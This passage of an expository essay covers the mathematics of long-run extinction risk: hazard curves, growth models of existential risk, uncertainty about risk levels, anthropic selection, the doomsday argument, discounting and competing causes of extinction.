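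If ε is too far above β, a growing economy raises the hazard faster than safety research can lower it, even if almost everyone works on safety, and catastrophe is certain. The threshold depends on how quickly research produces new ideas as the number of researchers grows. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, humanity could have a chance of survival at the optimistic end of the range Aschenbrenner cites for this rate, but not at the pessimistic end.

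Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a simpler model in which technology itself is the source of danger. The hazard is

h = b × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. When x is 1, people consume everything they can. A lower x means that they give up some consumption for safety, by banning a dangerous process or paying for protection. With x fixed, better technology always raises the hazard.

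Whether the hazard falls quickly enough depends on the parameter γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an additional unit of consumption falls by about γ%. The planner keeps cutting x until a further 1% cut in consumption would reduce welfare by as much as the added safety is worth. If γ is above 1, the welfare loss from that cut shrinks as society grows richer, while the value of civilisation's future approaches a limit. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk, and the hazard falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power 1 − γ. When γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, the hazard eventually halves every time consumption quadruples.

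In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1, whatever the planner's discount rate. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly to leave any such chance, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence from financial markets and labour supply that γ is above 1.

Their simulation also starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year today, but the hazard peaks after only about 25 years and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. Most of the risk is still to come when the hazard starts to fall, because the decline is slow, eventually about 0.4% a year. The total future hazard is about 0.43, of which only 0.03 comes before the peak.

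The decline in risk also requires people to give up a growing share of their possible consumption for safety. In the long run, possible consumption grows by 2% a year and actual consumption by 0.8%, so the share they consume halves about every 58 years. They keep getting richer, but they eventually give up nearly everything they could have consumed. This follows from the assumption that technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. The sacrifice would be smaller if some technologies, such as vaccines, lowered the risk directly.

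### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up all technology usually improves the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the short run. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time, and so reduces the area under the hazard curve. (They call this area "cumulative risk", but it is the cumulative hazard.) In their simulation, a ten-year jump in technology today raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped forever, the hazard would stay above zero and catastrophe would be certain. Catastrophe is also certain if technology grows very slowly and, with the simulation's parameters, even if it grows in proportion to the fifth power of time.

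Transition risks weaken this argument. If each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, faster progress only brings the danger forward. A participant in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made this point using Bostrom's picture of technologies as balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball destroys civilisation. Drawing faster doesn't change the chance that the next hundred balls include a black one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise, lower or leave unchanged transition risk, depending on whether new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together. If no existing technology is dangerous, the safest course is to stop developing new ones. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues in its abstract that some risky technologies may already exist, in which case the growth rate that minimises total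 risk is typically positive.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, according to the forum summary of his paper, but objects that the 2019 model ties the danger to consumption when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, making people willing to consume less would not make them much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 model avoids this criticism because its hazard rises with technology. The model still assumes that giving up consumption can offset that rise. If it can't, survival in the model would require consumption to fall towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that if the risk is high now, humanity can have a very long future only if the risk later becomes very low.

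The form of the hazard function is also uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI, growth and extinction, uses two alternatives to the 2019 formula. In one, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. In the other, it rises with consumption but never exceeds a fixed limit. If consumption grew exponentially, the hazard would rise linearly under the first and level off under the second, and extinction would eventually be certain under both. The study also warns that people might not recognise the danger until a powerful AI's values had become fixed, when spending on safety would come too late.

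A more basic objection concerns who makes the decisions. The planner in both models acts for everyone, but real governments compete. A commenter in the same thread argued that fear of conquest could drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they became. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result, and give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace and don't respond to technology. The hazard is

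h = (1 + t)ᵏ / (1 + t)²

where the numerator is the level of technology and the denominator comes from the safety measures. With k at 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. Speeding up technology so that k is 1.5 makes the total infinite and survival impossible. Whether growth helps therefore depends on whether safety keeps up with it, and the models get much of their optimism from assuming that a planner will make sure it does.

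Evidence can't yet settle whether existential risk will eventually fall. In Aschenbrenner's simulation the decline takes centuries, and until risk peaks, a world on its way to safety looks much like one heading for disaster. He regards the optimal path as a rough guide to what institutions might aim for, not a forecast of what any country will do.

### The same evidence under different hazard curves

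Forecasts of the near future can't show which curve is right. Suppose everyone agreed that the risk of extinction over the next 75 years was 2%. If the danger then ended, the risk over a thousand years would also be 2%. It would be 7% if the hazard followed the falling Weibull curve with k = ½, 24% if it stayed constant, and 97% if it followed the rising curve with k = 2.

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) carries out a more elaborate comparison, asking how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. He uses three kinds of model:

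- a time of perils;
- a Markov chain in which several dangers compete to cause the collapse;
- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

Sepulveda-Jimenez bases the rate of natural catastrophes on the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. He then updates the models on forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and subject experts. The median estimate ranges from about 1% to about 49% across the models. This gap is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and he attributes almost all of it to the choice of model structure. He concludes that a single figure for such a long period mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

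The range may overstate the effect of the curve's shape alone. Sepulveda-Jimenez labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes people have already solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend. If so, part of the gap comes from assuming a safer world. The forecasts are also about extinction, while the models are about collapse, and when he added a parameter relating the two, the data barely changed his initial assumption about its value. A forecast for 2100 fixes roughly one point on the survival curve, and the curve over the next nine centuries depends on what the modeller thinks will make the hazard rise or fall.

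## When the level of risk is unknown

People can agree on the shape of the hazard curve without knowing its level. Averaging the levels that seem possible and compounding the result over centuries understates the chance of survival, and the error is enormous over long spans.

### Average the survival probabilities, not the risks

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, but it is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The average is about 10%, which is the right probability of extinction in the first century. Over n centuries, the chance of survival is the average of two survival curves:

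S(n) = ½ × 0.8ⁿ + ½ × 0.9999ⁿ

After 10,000 centuries, the first term is practically zero and the second is about 18%. At a constant risk of 10%, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. The expected number of completed centuries is about 5,000 with the two possible levels of risk, compared with 9 at a constant 10%.

The two models first give different survival probabilities in the second century. A constant risk of 10% per century gives an 81% chance of surviving two centuries. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century, the chance is 82%, the average of 64% and 99.98%. The difference is exactly the variance of the risk. It arises because humanity is more likely to survive the first century if the risk is low, so survival is evidence of a low risk. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is 20%, given survival for n centuries, is 0.8ⁿ/(0.8ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ).

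| Century | Chance that the risk is 20%, given survival to its start | Period risk | Chance of reaching it | Chance of reaching it at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2nd | 44% | 8.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 5th | 29% | 5.8% | 70% | 66% |
| 11th | 10% | 2.0% | 55% | 35% |
| 21st | 1.1% | 0.24% | 50% | 12% |
| 51st | 0.001% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% |

The period risk falls from 10% to 0.24% by the 21st century, though neither possible level of risk has changed. Someone who knew the true level would see no fall, whereas in a time of perils the danger does decline. A hazard that really fell in this way would produce the same survival curve, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the curve alone.

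*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a blog post about extrapolating expert forecasts, shows how much this matters over a century. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is fixed at 5%, the chance of avoiding war for a hundred years is 0.6%. If the estimate starts at 5% but is revised downwards after each peaceful year, that chance is 17%. With inputs that the post describes as more realistic, the probability of war within the century is 76% at a fixed rate and 57% with updating.

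The effect is strongest when a danger may not exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is vulnerable to something that has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, but the cumulative risk can never exceed 10%. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would exceed 10% in 106 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay on discounting, applies this reasoning to superintelligent AI, which might turn out to be impossible. The essay quotes Talbot Page's remark that a hypothesis of this kind has only one "trial", because it is either true or false.

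### A uniform prior on a constant risk

A forecaster who knows nothing about the risk might treat every level from 0% to 100% per century as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, a prior being a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The chance of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all values of r:

S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

The risk in the nth century, given survival to its start, is 1 − S(n)/S(n − 1), which also equals 1/(n + 1). This risk is one half in the first century, one third in the second and one quarter in the third. This is an instance of the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to predict an event from its past record.

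The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Because the period risks add up to this series, eventual extinction is certain. The survival probabilities add up to the same series, so the expected number of completed centuries is infinite. This average is infinite even though humanity has only an even chance of completing one century, because it includes worlds where the risk is extremely close to zero and humanity lasts a very long time.

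The average is infinite only if the future is unlimited and the risk can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the Earth stays habitable for only another billion years, the expected number of completed centuries is about 16. If the forecaster instead excludes risks below 0.01% per century and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, the expected number is about 8, even with unlimited time. If the forecaster gives a 1% probability to a risk of exactly zero, eventual extinction is no longer certain, because humanity has a 1% chance of lasting forever.

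The uniform prior is hard to defend as a view of humanity's actual prospects. It gives even odds that the risk is above 50% per century, which few people believe. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. A forecaster who considers every *yearly* risk equally likely gets a 1 in 101 chance of surviving a century, instead of 1 in 2.

A more moderate prior favours low risks, with a density proportional to (1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹. The average risk is then 1/(b + 1), and

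S(n) = b/(b + n)

With b = 9, the risk in the first century is 10%, and humanity has a 47% chance of surviving ten centuries, compared with 35% if the risk is a constant 10% per century. Extinction is still eventually certain, and the expected lifetime is still infinite because this prior also allows risks arbitrarily close to zero.

A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior will, after eight centuries of survival, have the same distribution over the risk as one who starts with the b = 9 prior. The choice between these priors matters less as the survival record gets longer. After 2,000 centuries, the uniform prior gives a risk of 1 in 2,002 for the next century, and the b = 9 prior gives 1 in 2,010. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about that long, so either prior would put our risk for the next century at about 1 in 2,000 if future dangers were the same as past ones.

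### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humanity has survived to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. They compare how well different extinction rates predict that survival, without choosing a prior. At a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt), which is the likelihood of that rate. Their baseline is a rate of one in 100 million a year, which makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain.

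Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then look for rates that make survival far less likely than the baseline does. The likelihood falls to one in a million when μt is 13.8, which for 200,000 years means a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. It falls to one in ten when μt is 2.3, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. They conclude that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below about 1 in 14,000 (about 0.7% per century) and probably below about 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% per century).

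A longer record gives lower limits, but it requires the assumption that we share an extinction rate with earlier humans.

| Starting point | Years survived | Almost certainly below, per year | Probably below, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
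| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The probability that the rate is as high as 1 in 14,000 depends on the prior as well as the likelihood, so a likelihood of one in a million doesn't mean there is a one in a million chance of a rate that high. If someone initially thought this rate a thousand times as probable as the baseline, the record would make the baseline a thousand times as probable instead. Only an extreme prior could outweigh evidence this strong, but a reasonable one could outweigh the evidence for the 1 in 87,000 limit, which shifts the odds by only a factor of ten.

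Other evidence supports the limits. Estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, with one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but few would threaten the whole human species. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the last two million years, 74,000 years ago.

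### The objection from observer selection

No one could look back on a past in which humanity had died out, and some researchers think this undermines risk estimates based on our survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would prevent observers from existing. Similarly, Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers always live in places that have escaped planet-destroying events, however common those events are. They therefore use the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation to set their own limit of one such event per billion years.

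Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether this kind of selection could invalidate their result. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. They then count only the histories in which humans pass that step before dying out. If the step has the same chance of happening every year and takes an extremely long time on average, the likelihood becomes

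(1 + μt) × exp(−μt)

The correction moves the stricter limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. It is small because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that produced observers would have to do so quickly. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, those observers would on average have a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

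The argument fails if observers need a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, every human scientist would find at least 200,000 years of past survival, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving that long (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts such luck must also believe that the chance of observers appearing early was even smaller. Archaeology suggests otherwise, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

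Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a disaster that has a 50% chance of happening in each period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. In histories where humans are still alive, the disaster happened in only 1 period in 11:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The survivors' records therefore seem to understate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses the same kind of model and calls the size of this bias the "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

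Thomas replies that the calculation treats the 50% chance of disaster as known, when the survivors are trying to estimate it. They also have to consider how unlikely their survival would be at that rate. For example, humans would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of lasting twenty periods if the chance of disaster were 50%, and an 18% chance if it were 1 in 11. Long survival favours the lower figure, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

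Thomas applies this to the human record as well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers before dying out, but that fact is evidence of a low extinction rate. If it is included as evidence, the likelihood is exp(−μt) multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on μ, so the original limits still hold, even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear.

To defend this, Thomas imagines a present-day Martian who studies the Earth's historical record. Her existence doesn't depend on humanity's survival, so she could have found that humans had gone extinct. She and a human scientist know the same facts about the Earth, so they should draw the same conclusion about the risk. The argument assumes that if you know the chance of an event, you should be exactly that confident that it will happen, even if the event affects how many people ever exist. Thomas expects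 this premise to be controversial. Someone who rejects it may want a correction, but the correction would be small unless observers almost never appear early.

### Why the limit excludes new dangers

The 200,000-year record limits only the risks that have stayed constant or fallen over that time. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that science has made nuclear weapons possible in the last century and is likely to make more devastating weapons possible. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long would rule out only an extinction risk above 2.8% a year, a limit far too high to be useful.

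Natural risks can also worsen under modern conditions, for example if air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. The record is still somewhat informative in such cases, because anyone who puts the extinction risk from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, so the comparison doesn't establish that any new danger has exceeded the natural rate, though it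 does show how easily one could.

### The doomsday forecast

Fergus Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* uses no information about particular dangers. His main assumption is that we should expect our place in the order of human births to be typical, just as a person who doesn't know their blood type should expect to have a common one. We would then be unlikely to be among the first 1% of all humans who will ever live. This is the doomsday argument. In Simpson's version, the probability that the total number of humans will exceed N is r/N, where r is the number born so far.

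Simpson takes r to be about 100 billion, so there is an even chance that fewer than another 100 billion people will be born. With births constant at 140 million a year,

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/714)

where t is in years. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 700 years. The formula gives a 10.5% risk between 2016 and 2100. Simpson also allows the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower, which raises the risk, and reports 13%, or about 0.2% a year.

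This curve has the same form as b/(b + n), so its hazard falls over time, and the 0.2% annual risk shouldn't be extended into the distant future. Humanity has a 9% chance of lasting 7,140 years under this formula, but less than one in a million at a constant 0.2% a year. The forecast also doesn't contradict the much lower limit on natural risk, because Simpson's argument counts births, and for most of human history there were far fewer births each year than there are now.

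The most common objection is that we are more likely to exist in a universe with more observers, which would cancel the bias towards a small total. Simpson replies that many small civilisations, as well as a few large ones, can give a universe many observers. Our early birth rank favours many small ones, so a preference for more observers doesn't imply a longer future for us. But the exact forecast depends on his assumptions about how civilisations vary in size. If we knew how their sizes were distributed, our birth rank would only rule out totals smaller than the number of people already born.

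Converting births to years is also uncertain, as Simpson acknowledges. If the birth rate halved, the median of 700 years would double, and if people lived almost indefinitely and had very few children, the forecast might put no useful limit on humanity's lifetime. Thomas's principle about known chances challenges the argument more directly. Under this principle, if we knew the chance of extinction, our place in the birth order would give us no reason to adopt a different probability.

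### Extinction as a reason for discounting

Economists often reduce the weight they give future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, a 2006 report for the British government, rejected discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. It still used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out before then.

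*Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. The essay describes the figure for a century as plausible and the chances of longer survival as much too low. People have farmed for about 10,000 years, and at that rate they would almost certainly not survive another 10,000.

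The essay also notes that only extinction justifies this kind of discount. A nuclear war that killed most people would leave survivors whose welfare still counted, and greenhouse gases would affect other species even if humans were gone.

The implausible long-run figures come from treating the 0.1% rate as certain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's rate is at least ten times too high. The table shows what happens if 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely.

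| Years from now | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 0.01% a year | Average | Constant yearly rate that would give the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.045% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.024% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.011% |

Compounding the average of the two rates, 0.055%, would give only a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The correct constant rate falls from about 0.055% towards 0.01% as the horizon lengthens.

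### Why the lowest rate governs the long run

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for uncertain interest rates. Suppose that the rate will be rⱼ with probability pⱼ. At a known rate, a dollar paid at time t is worth exp(−rⱼt) today, so with the rate unknown its expected value today is

A(t) = Σ pⱼ × exp(−rⱼt)

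The effective discount rate at time t, R(t), is the rate at which A(t) is falling as a fraction of itself. It is an average of the possible rates, in which each rate has the weight

wⱼ(t) = pⱼ × exp(−rⱼt) / A(t)

The ratio of any higher rate's weight to that of the lowest rate, r₁, is wⱼ/w₁ = (pⱼ/p₁) × exp(−(rⱼ − r₁)t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. Eventually the lowest rate has almost all the weight, however small its initial probability. Weitzman also shows that R(t) falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates.

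If the rates are hazards instead of interest rates, the formulas describe extinction. A(t) becomes the survival probability S(t), and the weights become the probabilities of the different hazards given survival to time t.

The result is more secure for extinction than for interest rates. Economists have argued about whether Weitzman was right to average present values. Christian Gollier pointed out that a rule based on expected *future* value makes the effective interest rate rise towards the highest possible rate. That dispute doesn't arise for survival, because probability theory requires averaging the survival probabilities.

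Climate economics has a result similar to the infinite expected lifetime. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that the expected present value of climate damage grows without limit if the correct discount rate for future welfare might be arbitrarily close to zero.

Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result in reply to an online essay that favoured constant discounting. The essay argued that people will keep creating new dangers, and estimated that humanity could expect to last about another 8,200 years. Shulman thought that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, it is more than 50% likely to become extremely safe. He pointed to cheap ways of detecting diseases, settlements in space, and AI systems that could enforce treaties between countries. Leaving aside a few exotic possibilities, he put the risk to such a civilisation at around one in a million per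 century.

At that risk, the expected lifetime is 100 million years, so a 50% chance of reaching the safe state gives an average of about 50 million years, and a 1% chance gives a million. A 1 in 12,000 chance of lasting safety would add another 8,200 years to the essay's estimate, so the chance would have to be well below that to leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

### If lasting safety is very unlikely

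A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still expect humanity to die out fairly soon. Weitzman's result identifies the rate that matters most in the long run, but that rate may still be improbable. If the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, the chance of surviving for a very long time is no more than about one in a million. Even if that safety lasted 100 million years on average, it would add only about 100 years to humanity's expected lifetime.

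The sceptic's best argument is that the level of risk may not persist. The example with even odds between 20% and 0.01% assumes that whichever level is correct holds for ever. If each century's risk were instead drawn independently, with the same even odds, surviving one century would provide no evidence about the risk in the next. The chance of survival would then be exactly the same as with a constant risk equal to the average, about 10%.

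Even a small chance that a low risk will rise permanently greatly reduces the chance of long-term survival. Suppose an extinction risk of 0.01% per century has a 1% chance each century of rising permanently to 20%. The chance of surviving 10,000 centuries then falls from 18% to about 1 in 10⁴⁴. Weitzman accepts a similar limit on his own result. If low interest rates can last for a very long time but not for ever, his result holds for "far-distant" centuries but fails for "far-far-distant" millennia.

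A defender of constant discounting can therefore accept that the risk may someday be low, as long as they doubt that any safe condition would last for millions of years while people keep inventing dangerous technologies. In the discussion of the essay, one participant thought that AI systems with harmful goals could pose a risk of 1% to 5% per century even alongside well-behaved ones. Shulman replied that the well-behaved systems would vastly outnumber any new harmful system and could stop it from gaining resources.

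Shulman's argument requires only a modest chance that some such arrangement would last, while the essay's estimate requires near certainty that none would. Such confidence is hard to justify for institutions and technologies that don't yet exist. But history is little help in estimating how long they would last, because humanity has never had the kind of permanent, worldwide protection that Shulman describes.

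## Combining several causes of extinction

Humanity's total risk of extinction comes from many separate dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if a pandemic kills everyone in 2080, no war can do so in 2090. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces it to 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from other risks of death.

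Each cause can be assigned a hypothetical date on which it would end humanity if there were no other dangers. Humanity's actual time to extinction, T, is set by the earliest of these dates. "The risk from nuclear war by 2100" can then mean two things. The net risk is the chance that nuclear war would end humanity by 2100 if it were the only danger. The crude risk is the chance that nuclear war actually ends humanity by 2100, before any other cause does.

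### Hazards add, but probabilities don't

Suppose that over the next century cause A has a net risk of 10% and cause B a net risk of 5%, and that they are independent. Humanity survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the total risk is 14.5%. Without A it would be 5%, so removing A lowers the total risk by 9.5 percentage points instead of 10. The difference arises because there is a 0.5% chance that both causes would strike, in which case B would end humanity even without A.

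A's crude risk falls between these figures. If the hazards are constant, A comes first in about half of the futures in which both would strike, so A ends humanity in 9.75% of all futures and B in 4.75%. Crude risks always add up to the total risk. People who put the risk from A at 10%, 9.75% and 9.5% might therefore hold the same view of the danger but use different measures. The choice of measure hardly matters over a century, but the figures diverge if the same hazards continue for longer.

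| Centuries from now | Total risk | A's net risk | A's crude risk | Points saved by removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10% | 9.75% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 79% | 65% | 53% | 39 |
| 100 | practically 100% | 99.997% | 67% | 0.6 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0 |

A eventually causes extinction in two thirds of futures. Removing it doesn't change the probability of eventual extinction, but it triples humanity's mean lifetime, from 6.4 centuries to 19.5.

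Hazards are easier to combine. The cause-specific hazard λⱼ(t) is the rate at which cause j ends humanity at time t, given that humanity has survived every cause until then. Two causes have a negligible chance of both striking in the same instant, so the total hazard is just the sum:

h(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + … + λₖ(t)

In the example, A's hazard is 0.105 per century and B's is 0.051. Their sum is 0.157, and 1 − exp(−0.157) gives back the total risk of 14.5%. To get the crude risk of cause j by time t, multiply its hazard at each moment by the chance that humanity is still there to face it, and add up the results:

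Fⱼ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λⱼ(u) S(u) du

With constant hazards, A's share of all extinctions is 0.105/0.157, or 67%. The calculation is the same as for a Markov chain that ends in either extinction or lasting safety, except that the absorbing states are different causes of extinction. Both formulas hold even if the causes are linked. Independence matters only for calculating how likely A would be to cause extinction if B were absent.

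### Choosing which risk to reduce

When causes are independent, cutting one risk by a percentage point raises the total chance of survival by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. If A carries a 10% risk of extinction per century and B carries 5%, a one-point cut in A adds 0.95 points and a one-point cut in B adds 0.9. Removing one cause also makes removing the other more valuable. Removing B adds 4.5 points while A remains, but 5 points once A is gone. Over 100 centuries, removing either cause alone barely changes the chance of survival, while removing both raises it by almost 100 points.

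In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. On average, the 2,072 participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

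The mistake has little effect when every risk is low. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga compared survival chances of 90% and 99% and found that a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second.

Judging dangers one at a time can also lead to too much spending. Martin and Pindyck (2015) find in *Averting Catastrophes* that averting every catastrophe may not be worth the total cost, even if averting each one would be worth its own cost.

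### Causes that are linked

If the net risks are still 10% for A and 5% for B, the total risk depends on how the two causes are related. It is 10% if B would cause extinction only in futures where A would too, and 15% if there is no future in which both would. Independence gives 14.5%, close to the top of this range.

Two causes are positively dependent if futures with a high risk from one tend to have a high risk from the other. Lindqvist notes that machine parts often fail together because they share a load or a working environment. Similarly, hostility between great powers could make both nuclear war and biological warfare more likely. Suppose relations are equally likely to be hostile or friendly. In a hostile century, the risk is 18% from A and 9% from B. In a friendly one, the risks are 2% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the total risk is now 14.2%.

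The total is lower because more of the danger falls in the same futures, and humanity can go extinct only once in each. The effect grows over time if relations stay as they are. In that case, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving ten centuries. The chance would be 31% if each danger depended on a separate condition with the same possible levels of risk, and 21% if the risks were known to be exactly 10% and 5% every century.

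Dependence lowers the total only if the net risks stay the same. A forecaster who learns that a nuclear war would leave the survivors more vulnerable to disease may need to raise the estimates of both the net risk from disease and the total.

People disagree about how much dependence to assume. In a forum post on existential risks, Jonas treated the uncertainties about different causes as independent. A reader objected that some uncertainties, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affect many causes at once. Jonas conceded that the uncertainties might not always be independent but thought they often would be.

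### Why data on first failures can't settle it

Even a long record of extinctions would not show how strongly the causes were linked. If, within a century, cause A wiped out the people on 975 of 10,000 planets like ours and cause B wiped out those on 475, the crude risks would be 9.75% and 4.75%. But nobody could observe what A would have done on the 475 planets where B caused extinction first.

| What A would have done on B's 475 planets within the century | A's net risk | Points saved by removing B |
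|---|---|---|
| Struck none of them | 9.75% | 4.75 |
| Struck as often as independence implies | 10% | 4.5 |
| Struck all of them | 14.5% | 0 |

All three rows fit the record equally well, but they imply very different benefits from removing B.

Recording the exact dates wouldn't show whether the causes are independent. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that for any set of crude survival curves, there is a model with independent causes that reproduces them exactly. A good fit from such a model is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

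Tsiatis gives an example with two linked diseases. If the first were the only danger, a patient would have a 37% chance of surviving ten units of time. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the diseases were independent would put that chance at 14% if the link were weak and 0.2% if it were strong. The link is negative, meaning that patients who would resist one disease for longer tend to die sooner from the other, so assuming independence makes the first disease look deadlier than it is. If the link were positive, the same assumption would make the disease look less deadly than it is.

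For humanity, there isn't even a record of which cause of extinction strikes first, because our species is the only case and it is still alive. Estimates of how the risks depend on each other therefore have to come from knowledge of how the dangers work, such as whether the same governments, technologies or conflicts contribute to several of them.

### The number of threats on the list

A forecaster who knows little about the dangers might start by listing them and giving each the same prior. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) study a model of this kind in *Universal Doomsday*. Civilisations face N independent threats, and the fraction that survive each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average surviving fraction for each threat is one half, so the chance of surviving all of them is 2⁻ᴺ. This is 50% with one threat and about 3% with five.

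The answer therefore depends on how the forecaster divides up the dangers. If "war" is a single entry, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving it. If the forecaster splits the entry into nuclear war and biological war, the chance drops to 25%, although nothing about the world has changed. A uniform prior on risk over time has a similar problem, since choosing years instead of centuries changes the forecast.

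Gerig and colleagues then add a version of the doomsday argument. They suppose that civilisations that survive every threat grow R times larger than the others. If many such civilisations existed, most people would live in one, so the fact that we live in a small one suggests that few exist. When R is a million, the argument lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 7% with one threat, and from 25% to 1% with two. Splitting one threat into two therefore cuts the chance of survival to a seventh of its previous value, rather than half. The three physicists disagree about the self-indication assumption, which would cancel this update.

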